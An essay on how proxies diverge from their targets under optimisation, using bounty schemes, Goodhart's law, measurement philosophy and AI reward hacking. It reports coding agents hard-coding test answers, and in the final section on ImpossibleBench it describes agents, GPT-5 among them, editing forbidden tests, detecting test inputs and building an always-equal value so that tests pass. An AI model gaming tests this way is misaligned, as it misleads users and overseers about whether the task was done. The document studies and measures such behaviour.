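# How to tell that a proxy has diverged from its target when only proxies can be observed

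## Proxies, targets and how optimisation separates them

A proxy is an observable measure that people use in place of a target, which is the thing they care about but cannot measure directly. A school cannot directly observe what its pupils have learned, so it sets an exam. A doctor worried about strokes measures blood pressure. Most proxies are useful because a better reading usually goes with a better result on the target. But there are often easier ways to improve the reading than by improving the target, and anyone under pressure to improve the reading tends to find them.

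In 1902 the French colonial government of Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, tried to exterminate the rats in the city's new sewers, first by hiring teams of catchers. The historian Michael Vann, who found the daily tallies in a French archive, told the radio programme Freakonomics that the count reached 20,114 rats on 12 June. The government then offered the whole population a bounty of about a cent for each tail, and thousands of tails came in. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts that live rats without tails were soon running about the city. Vann explains in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (Made in China Journal) that residents were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go to breed, while smugglers brought in more from all over Tonkin, the region around Hanoi. A health official eventually found a rat farm just outside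 the city.

The target here was a smaller rat population and the proxy was the number of tails. Optimisation pressure is any process that selects or changes things so as to raise the proxy, and in Hanoi it was the bounty. The optimiser is whoever or whatever applies that pressure, in this case the colonial government. Divergence is a change after which a rise in the proxy no longer indicates a rise in the target. Once the rat farms were running, another thousand tails no longer indicated fewer rats and may have indicated more. John and colleagues call this "proxy failure" and point out that it is often partial. They also argue that it can happen without cheating. Their other cases include mating displays in animals and reward signals in the brain, where nobody intends to game anything.

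The same terms fit a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software over many steps with little supervision. Its developers often grade it with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of the code on a fixed input and compare the result with the expected one. The target is a program that does what the user wanted, and the proxy is the share of tests passed. The optimiser is the training algorithm, which reinforces whatever behaviour led to passes. A function meant to sort any list can pass three tests by storing the three expected answers. Real agents do subtler versions of this. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists code that branches on the tests' sample inputs or expected strings. It also describes an agent that, while repairing a date-handling library, noticed which settings the tests used and shaped its logic around them. In *SpecBench* (2026), every leading agent passed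 nearly all the visible tests but did worse on hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

AI researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where a system scores highly on its training or test signal without doing the intended task. For code, the rubric in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) defines a hack as any way of passing the tests without solving the task, including writing the tests' answers into the program. For the many tasks that have no tests to run, developers often use a reward model. They ask people to judge or compare a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use the second model's score to train the first. This score is a proxy two steps removed from the target, because it estimates what a person would approve of, and people sometimes approve of bad answers. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards,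 and Society* (2026) treats reward hacking as a case of Goodhart's law and notes that models trained on human feedback inherit the problem.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law began as an aside about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person entry on a central-banking blog, evidently by Goodhart, gives the background. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to guide policy by the quantity of money, hoping to control inflation. There are several ways to measure that quantity, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. The oil shock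 and a property boom and bust would have weakened them anyway, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked.

The narrator calls the remark "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also gives two reasons why it might hold. People change their behaviour when their rules change, and the authorities like to be able to claim success, so they may ignore manipulation of the figures.

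The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By "target" she means the proxy that people are told to hit, not the thing they ultimately care about. Her wording is stronger than Goodhart's, since he described only a tendency. Many measures stay informative for years after someone attaches a reward to them.

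The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more weight people give a quantitative indicator in social decisions, the stronger the temptation to falsify it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. This is known as Campbell's law. One of his illustrations was a scheme in Texarkana that paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the test, which made the scores worthless as evidence about learning and also took up lesson time. The second effect is more worrying, because it means that pressure on a proxy can lower the target as well as make the proxy a worse measure of it.

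### Four mechanisms and the traces they leave

Neither law explains how a proxy diverges from its target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. Each leaves a different trace in the data, so a check that detects one can miss another.

Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. Write the proxy as M = G + ε, where G is the value of the target and ε is random error. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G, and probably a lucky ε too. Suppose that G and ε are independent and normally distributed around zero. The expected target value of a candidate who scores m is then

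E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(ε)).

If job performance and interview error have equal variance, an employer who hires an applicant scoring 4 points above average in the interview should expect performance only 2 points above average on the job. Every imperfect proxy produces some shortfall like this. An employer can detect it by scoring the selected applicants again in a new interview with independent error. Their scores will fall on average by a predictable amount, even though nobody cheated and the applicants haven't changed.

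When errors are normally distributed, stricter selection still brings in better candidates on average, so proxy scores need to be discounted but the proxy has not diverged from its target in the strict sense. According to results reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection stays useful as long as extreme values of the target are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection on the proxy first becomes useless and can then do harm, with the expected target value of the selected group falling as the threshold rises. In these cases, the top-ranked candidates owe their position mostly to large errors and would lose most of their lead if they were measured again.

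Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the ordinary conditions under which someone checked the proxy against the target. Sometimes the original model was too simple. A straight line, for example, can fit a gentle curve well until selection reaches the part where the curve bends. Sometimes the relationship itself changes at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed its makers designed it for, so readings near the top of the scale correspond to more damage than the older data would suggest. Training can likewise push a reward model outside the range in which it was checked, by producing answers unlike any that people judged.

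A sign of extremal Goodhart is that the proxy readings, or the things that produced them, lie outside the region where anyone last compared proxy and target. We can check this without observing the target. It is only a warning. The old relationship may well continue into the new region, but we no longer have evidence that it does.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the optimiser intervenes, rather than only choosing among existing cases, and the intervention raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the target. In the crudest version, a teacher alters the grades. In a milder one, a teacher drills general exam technique. Before the drilling, scores on two different tests correlated partly because some pupils were better at taking tests. Once every pupil has the technique, that skill varies less and the scores correlate more weakly. This can happen even if the teacher understood the original relationship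 perfectly well, because the intervention changes it.

In the data, the proxy changes without the other measures that used to change with it. For example, grades rise, but results in the next course, which used to improve when students learned more, stay the same. The old pattern should still hold among cases where nobody intervened, so an untreated comparison group is valuable. Selection on noise does not produce this difference between treated and untreated cases.

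In adversarial Goodhart, other people use what they know about the proxy to pursue their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include two situations. In one, which they link to Campbell's law, people already want something and arrange for it to coincide with high proxy readings. In the other, the optimiser's incentive gives them their motive. Economists call this second situation the cobra effect, after a story that a bounty on snakes in colonial India led people to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant call that event only "supposed", and the Hanoi rats are a better example because archival evidence supports the account. A proxy can diverge in these ways even if nobody manipulated the past data. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a prediction rule fitted to honest data. The people whose behaviour it predicts then alter their inputs whenever they gain more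 than they lose by doing so.

Deliberate gaming tends to leave implausible records, and changes that begin when the reward does. In 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, offered hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig they killed there. Every tail came with a form stating where the hunter had shot the pig. Robert Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher who was tracking the pigs, told Freakonomics about claims of 30 kills in two weeks on a sandy hill where the army drove its tanks. A local meat processor was also getting calls from people who wanted to collect spare tails. Of the four traces, this one is the least dependable because the people who leave it have a reason to hide it, and a hunter who bought a tail could have reported a more plausible location.

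### Poor proxies, diverged proxies and fallen targets

When a proxy looks good and the target turns out badly, the proxy may have diverged, but there are two other possible explanations. A simple formula helps to distinguish them. Suppose that the expected value of the target is a + bP, where P is the proxy reading. The number b is how much a one-unit higher reading raises our estimate of the target, and a covers everything else that affects the target.

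A proxy that was always poor has a b near zero from the beginning, even without pressure. A diverged proxy once had a clearly positive b, which fell to zero or below under pressure. If the target has fallen for unrelated reasons, a has dropped but b is unchanged, so a higher reading still indicates more of the target than a lower one. A poor proxy needs replacing even if all the incentives disappear, while a diverged one might recover if the pressure were removed. Changing the measure doesn't help when the target has fallen for unrelated reasons. These cases are hard to tell apart because a and b both describe the target, which nobody can observe.

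Hanoi's count of rat tails was already a somewhat poor proxy before it diverged from its target. It measured how many rats were killed rather than how many remained, and a pair of rats can produce 35 to 70 offspring a year, according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*. Even an honest tally of 20,000 in a day could mean that the catchers were reducing the population or that the sewers were full of rats. Rat farming and smuggling then made the count worse, because a tail no longer guaranteed that a sewer rat had died.

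At Fort Benning, divergence was hard to separate from other causes. Holtfreter estimated that the base had around 1,000 pigs when the bounty began. A year and a half later, hunters had handed in more tails than that, yet his tracking and trapping data showed that the population was growing. Some of the tails probably came from elsewhere, which is divergence. But a drought had also just ended, which gave the pigs more to eat regardless of the bounty. The programme itself also made things worse, because the base gave hunters free canteen waste to use as bait and the surviving pigs grew fat on it. Holtfreter could observe the target almost directly, which most people in this position can't, but the share of each cause is still unknown.

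Goodhart's observation about money provides one way to separate the effects of optimisation pressure from those of outside events. The oil shock affected every measure of money, whether or not central banks had chosen it to guide policy. If the chosen measures broke down most, the shock alone is a poor explanation. However, the banks chose the measures with the steadiest records, and an unusually steady record is usually due partly to luck, so the chosen measures would have become somewhat less steady even if nobody had reacted to the policy.

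## Why the proxy's own record cannot show divergence

At Fort Benning, Holtfreter could compare the count of pig tails with his own tracking data. Most people who rely on a proxy have nothing comparable, and a short argument suggests that they can never find out whether it has diverged:

1. To diagnose divergence, one must compare the proxy with the target.
2. Nobody can observe the target.
3. Therefore, nobody can diagnose divergence.

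The second premise seems to follow from the decision to use a proxy. As the philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), we would hardly need a proxy if we could measure what we care about. AI training fits the premise closely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward and describes the true reward as unobserved, so developers can't calculate the gap from the proxy reward alone.

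People do sometimes catch a proxy diverging. The health official in Hanoi did so by finding a rat farm, without counting the rats in the sewers. At least one premise must therefore be too strong, and six ways of getting evidence each provide an exception to one premise. Known-answer cases provide exceptions to the second, at least for a few cases, because whoever builds the case sets the correct verdict in advance. The other five provide exceptions to the first. A held-out indicator, a second measure that nobody has optimised, can replace the target in the comparison. Inspecting the work can show what produced a high reading. For example, anyone who opens a sorting function and finds three stored answers knows that it doesn't sort. Triangulation compares measures that work in different ways. Error estimation is a separate, statistical method. If three measures make independent errors, we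 can calculate each one's error rate from how often they agree. An inconsistency check tests only whether a set of readings could all be accurate at once.

All six need new data or an assumption in addition to the proxy's readings, because the same readings are compatible with opposite histories of the target.

### Two runs with the same record

Neth works with a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. It describes the world as a list of features, each with a numerical level and a minimum. The true value depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so the features cannot all be high at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an optimiser that maximises the proxy also pushes every omitted feature to its minimum. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources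 to raise a feature the proxy includes, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

In Neth's example there are two features, x and y, which could stand for happiness and beauty. The true value is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can go below zero, and together they must satisfy

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads instead to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25.

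Neth starts from the state (3, 3), where the true value is 6. Suppose a second run starts from (3, 0), where the true value is 3. In both runs, the optimiser raises x in the same steps and doesn't change y until the constraint forces it to lower y.

| Proxy reading (x) | True value, starting from (3, 3) | True value, starting from (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 3.58 | 6.58 | 3.58 |
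| 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

In the first run the proxy diverges at 3.58, and from then on each further gain in x comes with a larger loss in y. In the second run it never diverges. The first column is the same in both runs, so no statistical analysis of it could tell them apart. Even a perfect measurement of the true value at the end would not be enough, because both runs finish in the same state. We would also need to know the initial value of y.

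Neth gives a condition, called Actual Balance, under which maximising the proxy must eventually leave us worse off than when we started. It requires that some feature the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition, since no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25. The start at (3, 0) fails it because y is already at its minimum. A start at (2, 2), which Neth also considers, fails because its true value is only 4, so even losing all of y leaves a small gain. Whether optimisation does harm in the end therefore depends on how much of the unmeasured feature could be lost. The condition concerns only where optimisation ends up, and Neth is clear that it cannot be used to predict how soon the harm arrives.

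This is consistent with the traces described earlier, such as the claims about pigs on a sandy hill. Holtfreter found those claims implausible because he knew where wild pigs live. Someone who knew nothing about pigs and saw only a list of tail counts, without locations, would have had no reason to be suspicious.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The two-run example is small, but the problem is general. The computer scientists Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, consider a model that sorts inputs into classes. They want to estimate how often it is wrong on new inputs when nobody has supplied the right answers. They point out that this is impossible without some assumption. Write x for an input and y for its correct label. The distribution of inputs and labels together is

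p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x).

A model's error rate depends on both p(x), the distribution of inputs, and p(y | x), the chance of each label given the input. We can learn p(x) as precisely as we like by collecting unlabelled inputs, but they give us no information about p(y | x). If a model labels a thousand new images, the images and the model's answers are the same whether it got all of them right or none.

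Steinhardt and Liang give an extreme case. A model learns to tell pictures of the digit 0 from pictures of the digit 1. Then the definitions of 0 and 1 are swapped, and nothing else changes. A model that was right 98% of the time is now right 2% of the time, and nobody could tell from the pictures. Even their method, which estimates error from three independent sources of evidence, cannot detect the swap, because it has to assume that the model still matches the correct labels better than any reshuffling of them.

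Let x be whatever we can observe, including the proxy, and let y be the target. The number b introduced earlier, which is how much a one-unit higher reading raises our estimate of the target, summarises p(y | x). Suppose an exam asks pupils to prove a theorem. Before coaching, a full-mark answer usually came from a pupil who could construct the proof. After coaching, it usually comes from one who has memorised it. The answers might be the same word for word, and collecting ten times as many wouldn't reveal the change.

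People usually assume that the relation between a proxy and its target hasn't changed since someone last checked it. This is often reasonable for a measure that nobody is trying to raise. Under optimisation pressure, however, that assumption is in doubt, so it can't be used as evidence that the proxy still tracks the target.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Priyanka Bajaj (2026) distinguishes structural blindness, where no function of the available signals could reveal a failure, from incidental blindness, where a suitable check exists but nobody is running it. Structural blindness calls for a different kind of evidence, such as human judgements of a model's outputs. Incidental blindness is easy to mistake for structural blindness, but fixing it only requires running the existing check.

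One of Bajaj's examples is Horizon, the accounting system that the UK Post Office used from 1999. It produced discrepancies that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Auditors treated Horizon's output as the truth, so their audits could only confirm it. An audit that relies on the proxy's own record cannot show that the proxy has diverged from its target, however thorough the audit is.

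Whether blindness is structural depends on which signals we count as available. Bajaj describes a one-line error in a widely used open-source library for training language models. The error corrupted the training updates, yet the training loss fell as usual and the evaluation scores appeared to improve. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a specification of the method. Bajaj classes this as structural because no measurement taken during training could have exposed the error. But anyone could have compared the code with the specification earlier, so the failure was undetectable only from the training metrics.

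### Stopping without detecting divergence

Even if nobody can detect divergence from the proxy alone, an optimiser might be able to stop before doing much harm. Neth discusses a strategy called "chill optimization". We construct the best proxy we can, optimise it for a while, and stop if things start getting worse. Then we look for a better proxy and begin again. This requires only a sense of whether the true value is rising or falling, not a measurement of it. In the example above, the strategy would stop the first run soon after x passed 3.58 and let the second run finish.

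*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) strengthens the case for stopping early. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation of the proxy intensifies. If the reward rises and then starts to fall, further optimisation won't bring it back up, so an optimiser who stops at the turning point misses no later gains, but the theorem doesn't show where that point is.

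*Critical-State RL* (2026) uses a toy calculation to illustrate what happens when an optimiser can only observe the proxy. The proxy is 1 − e^(−θ), where θ is a number that training gradually increases. The true value is the proxy minus a penalty of cθ. With c = 0.15, the proxy rises from 0.847 at step 10 to 0.969 at step 60, while the true value peaks at 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. The calculation then adds some noise to the evaluations and stops training once the score has failed to improve for a while. Over 400 repetitions, training stopped at step 9.2 on average when the score was the true value, and at step 19.0 when it was the proxy.

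In this case, stopping late reduced the average true value only slightly, from 0.560 to 0.547. But the size of the reduction depends on c, which doesn't appear in the formula for the proxy. With c = 0.45, the proxy follows the same curve, while the true value peaks at step 2 and falls almost back to its starting value of zero by step 10. A rule based only on the proxy would stop at the same time in both cases.

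Neth concedes that chill optimization assumes knowledge that is hard to get. If the true value depends on things we can't measure, we may not know whether it is rising or falling. Harmful effects may also take time to appear, and the optimizer will keep doing damage until they do. Even a visible fall may have a cause other than optimization. Optimization might be helping while hostile agents or a natural disaster make things worse overall, and stopping it would then make them worse still. Causes were hard to separate at Fort Benning, where the end of a drought was increasing the number of pigs during the bounty scheme.

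Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed the more ambitious remedy of repeatedly changing the proxy. At each stage, the proxy should include the features whose changes currently matter most and least to the true value, while the optimiser holds everything else constant. They proved that this leads to the best feasible state, given a further technical condition. Neth objects that choosing the features requires measuring how the true value responds to each one, and anyone who could do that would no longer face the dilemma.

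Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, assume a limit on how different the proxy and the true reward can be. They stop optimizing the proxy as soon as some possible true reward within that limit could begin to fall, rather than trying to detect divergence.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions earn reward. Each possible way of behaving can be described by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. This makes every behaviour a point in space, and together the possible behaviours fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and training moves the agent's behaviour as far as it can go in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away from the proxy's, both rewards rise at first. Eventually the behaviour reaches a face of the solid and has to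 move along it, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

Suppose we are confident that the angle between the two directions is at most θ. The rule is to stop at the first step where

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance when the agent moves straight in the proxy's direction. The reason is geometric. If the agent's path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at a rate of ‖R‖ cos φ. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is φ + θ away from the path. We can be sure that the true reward is rising only while φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, which is the same as saying that cos φ is greater than sin θ. If θ is 30 degrees, for example, the agent should stop once the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate.

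The rule makes the right decision in both runs above. By the same geometry, the angle between x and x + y is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. From (3, 3), the optimiser moves along the x axis at a rate of 1 until it reaches the constraint at x = 3.58. Each further unit of x then requires giving up 1.5 units of y, and the rate drops to 0.55. This is below the threshold, so the rule stops the optimiser there, with a true value of 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. From (3, 0), the optimiser moves along the x axis to x = 4.25 at a rate of 1, and the rule never stops it.

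However, this works only because the distance moved includes changes in y. If we can't measure y, we can't calculate the distance, and the two runs are again indistinguishable. The rule suits cases, such as a simulated agent, where we can observe everything the optimiser does and are uncertain only about how much it is worth. Schools and economies usually don't meet these conditions.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly generated networks of states. They had constructed the true rewards themselves, so they could check the results. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but the agent also lost between 10% and 44% of its reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. That is a large loss for protection that about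 four in five experiments didn't need, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding divergence is essential.

The stopping rule's guarantee depends on the choice of θ. If θ is too large, the agent stops earlier than it needed to, but if θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgement of the true reward where that is practical. The first option relies on the learned reward remaining as accurate under optimisation as it was on the data used to build it, and the second amounts to partial access to the target.

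Other recent methods rely on similar assumptions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) assumes a ceiling on how much the proxy can misstate the true reward, which may rise as a model moves further from its starting behaviour, and derives from it a limit on the proxy's overestimate. It leaves checking the ceiling for a real evaluator to separate empirical work. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a model against a set of possible rewards that correlate strongly enough with the true one. Both methods can limit the damage if their assumptions hold, but neither can check those assumptions from the proxy's readings.

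### The regress of reference measures

The alternative is to check the proxy against a better measure, but that measure is also a proxy. A school can compare its exam results with long interviews, but interviews favour articulate pupils. A developer can compare a reward model with human judges, but judges sometimes approve of bad answers. If the school checks its interviews against pupils' later performance at work, it then has to ask how well employers measure that performance.

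Research on reward models illustrates this regress. In a 2023 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against a proxy reward model and found that the models' scores on a "gold" reward first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the gold reward was another fixed model, standing in for human annotators. This was a sensible way to study how two measures separate under optimization. But the annotators' judgments would themselves have been a proxy for the quality of the answers, so the experiment measured divergence from a reference two steps away from the target.

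Physicists once faced the same difficulty with temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls it the problem of nomic (lawlike) measurement, and *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on his book of that name, breaks it into four steps. We want to measure a quantity X. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y. To do this, we need a law, X = f(Y). But to test whether we have the right f, we would have to know X as well as Y.

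For a thermometer, X is the temperature and Y is the height of the liquid. Makers marked the liquid's height in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divided the space between evenly. Thermometers with different liquids agreed at the two ends and disagreed in the middle:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

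At most one of these liquids could be expanding evenly with temperature, and no one had a thermometer known to be correct to test them against.

In 1772 De Luc mixed hot and cold water to find out which thermometer fluid was most accurate. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should end up exactly halfway between the two, which was 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc concluded that mercury was the most accurate. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Deciding between them would have required measuring how much heat water takes up at each temperature, which requires a reliable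 thermometer. Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by checking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another.

Philosophers call the general version of this the problem of coordination. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Eran Tal, 2013) illustrates it with mass. We need reliable measurements of mass to test a theory of mass, but to check that the measurements are reliable, we need to know how mass relates to force and motion, which is part of the theory. In *The Problem of Coordination*, a 2008 book chapter, Bas van Fraassen concludes that we cannot settle what counts as measuring a quantity without also settling what the quantity is.

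One early response was to define each quantity as whatever a particular procedure measures, so that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light pulses are strictly two different quantities. This stops the regress, but it also makes it impossible to express the worry that a proxy has diverged from its target. If learning is whatever the exam measures, then coaching that raises scores raises learning by definition, and the exam can never diverge from learning.

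Chang and van Fraassen accept the circle but deny that it is vicious. People began with their sense of hot and cold and noticed that liquids expand in roughly the circumstances that feel hotter. They then built instruments more consistent than the sense of touch and used them to correct it. Caves, for example, feel cooler in summer than in winter but are warmer. Better instruments permitted better theories, which led to better instruments. Chang argues that this is real progress, but that we should not call it getting closer to the truth, because we can never compare our measurements with temperature itself.

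Alistair Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts this history but thinks Chang gives up too much. Successful measurements converge, meaning that methods with different theoretical assumptions give the same value, and they become more precise, meaning that repeated readings fall closer together. Investigators can decide which kind of bubbling to call boiling, but once they adopt a numerical scale, they can't decide how far apart their readings are. If nature were not stable at that point, no choice of definitions would bring the readings together. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Perrin derived it from the jiggling of particles in a liquid and Millikan from the charge on oil drops. By 2014 physicists knew it to more than nine significant figures. Isaac concludes that measurements like these represent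 stable features of the world, even if our theories about those features turn out to be wrong.

I find Isaac's reply convincing for physical constants, but it carries over only partly to proxies under pressure.

It covers only quantities on a scale where distances are meaningful, which excludes rankings and most grades. Precision is also weak evidence when people have a reason to produce the reading. Two clerks in Hanoi could have counted the same pile of rat tails and agreed exactly. People, unlike oil drops, can respond to incentives, and when they do, two measures may agree because the same trick raises both.

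The regress is less damaging than it appears, because an imperfect reference measure can reveal that a proxy has diverged as long as it doesn't share the weakness being tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses someone who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. This looks circular, because the thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated. But the experimenter can first check it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which rests on different assumptions and doesn't depend on thermal expansion. Similarly, an interview that favours articulate pupils can still reveal that others have memorised their proofs.

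### Costly, latent and indeterminate targets

The second premise of the dilemma, that nobody can observe the target, covers several different situations.

Sometimes the target can be observed, but only at high expense or after a delay. A company can pay experts to examine a few of the programs its coding agent wrote. A doctor who lowers a patient's blood pressure can eventually find out whether the patient has a stroke. The second premise is then false for some cases or at some later date, and the problem becomes one of sampling and timing. A random sample of expert verdicts can reveal divergence across all the programs, provided that the agent can't tell which ones the experts will examine. Delay is harder to overcome. By the time the stroke figures arrive, they reflect treatment from years ago, and the relation between proxy and target may have changed since.

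Other targets are latent, which means that they exist and affect what we observe but can never be observed directly. Understanding of English is one example, because we can only infer it from a pupil's answers. For these targets the second premise is true, so we have to reject the first and look for divergence in the target's effects. The psychologist Denny Borsboom, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this definition, coaching undermines a test when differences in coaching, rather than in understanding, come to cause the differences in scores. We can look for evidence of that without observing understanding, for instance by comparing coached and uncoached pupils.

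*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the intentions of someone using a coding agent as latent in this way. The written prompt conveys only part of the user's mental picture of the program, which includes options they have already rejected. An agent can therefore follow the prompt exactly and still violate the user's intention. But part of this target can be observed with effort, since the user can often recognise a violation on seeing it. On other points, the user may never have formed an intention.

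That last possibility leads to a more radical objection. In *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, a reply to John and colleagues' article on proxy failure, the psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols (2024) argues that proxies shouldn't be classified as successes or failures. Most of them, he writes, are "impossible translations of abstract, polysemous goals" into concrete measures. In his view, whether a proxy appears to succeed depends on a society's willingness to keep up the illusion that it is achieving the goal. If he is right, the trouble with the dilemma is that there is no definite target to observe or compare with anything.

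The objection does not apply to the Hanoi case, because the sewers held a definite number of rats even though nobody knew what it was. It is stronger for goals such as a good education or a fair society. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt discuss such concepts, including poverty and the quality of PhD programmes, whose boundaries are fuzzy and vary with context. They argue that any single scale loses some of the concept's meaning, and that we should use a table of indicators or different measures for different purposes.

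But an outcome can still miss a vague target. Suppose people disagree about how much beauty matters compared with happiness in the run that began at (3, 3). If a unit of beauty is worth w units of happiness, the true value starts at 3 + 3w and ends at 4.25, so it falls whenever w is above about 0.42. People who put w between 0.5 and 2 will disagree about how good each state is, but they should all agree that maximising x made things worse. Neth makes a related point about Actual Balance, which requires only that some states be better than others, not that we can rank every pair.

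When a target is indeterminate, we first have to say which interpretations of it are acceptable, then ask whether the proxy has diverged under all of them. If a university raises its graduation rate by passing students who have learned nothing, it has failed on any reasonable view of education. If it raises the rate by replacing lectures with practical training, some acceptable views will count that as an improvement and others as a loss, and measuring the students further would not settle the disagreement.

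## Test cases built so that the right answer is known

Even when nobody can observe a target in general, someone can set its value in advance for a few cases. For example, a clinic that sends urine samples to a drug-testing laboratory sees only the laboratory's reports, which are a proxy for what the samples contain. But a chemist can add a measured amount of a drug to clean urine, and the clinic can send it in under an invented patient's name. If the report comes back negative, the clinic knows the laboratory is wrong without needing a more accurate test. In 1985, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control published a trial of this kind, covering 13 laboratories that served 262 methadone clinics. On samples containing barbiturates, the laboratories' error rates ranged from 11% to 94%.

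A sample like this is a known-answer case. To look for divergence under optimisation pressure, we also have to build each case so that a high proxy score and success on the target cannot occur together. We then run the optimised system on many such cases and count the high scores, each of which is a known failure on the target. Applying the result to ordinary work assumes that the system behaves there as it does in the cases we built.

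### Tasks that an honest agent must fail

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built cases of this kind for coding agents. They started from SWE-bench, where the agent fixes reported bugs in large open-source projects, and LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems. They then had a language model alter the unit tests to contradict the written task. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, an altered test might require it to report that 7 is not prime. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer to a wrong one. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a copy with a different expected answer. Agents were told to follow the written task over the tests, so a correct program fails and any pass means the agent cheated.

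This works only if the altered tasks are impossible. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test suite against the project's own correct fix and against the unfixed code, both of which should fail. They discarded 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of the two passed, which left 349 tasks in each version. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they did not check its 103 tasks this way.

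OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting ones and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The last figure represents only three tasks, which faulty alterations could explain, but the SWE-bench figures are far too high for that. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the test's inputs, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. In one run, GPT-5 created a type of value that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

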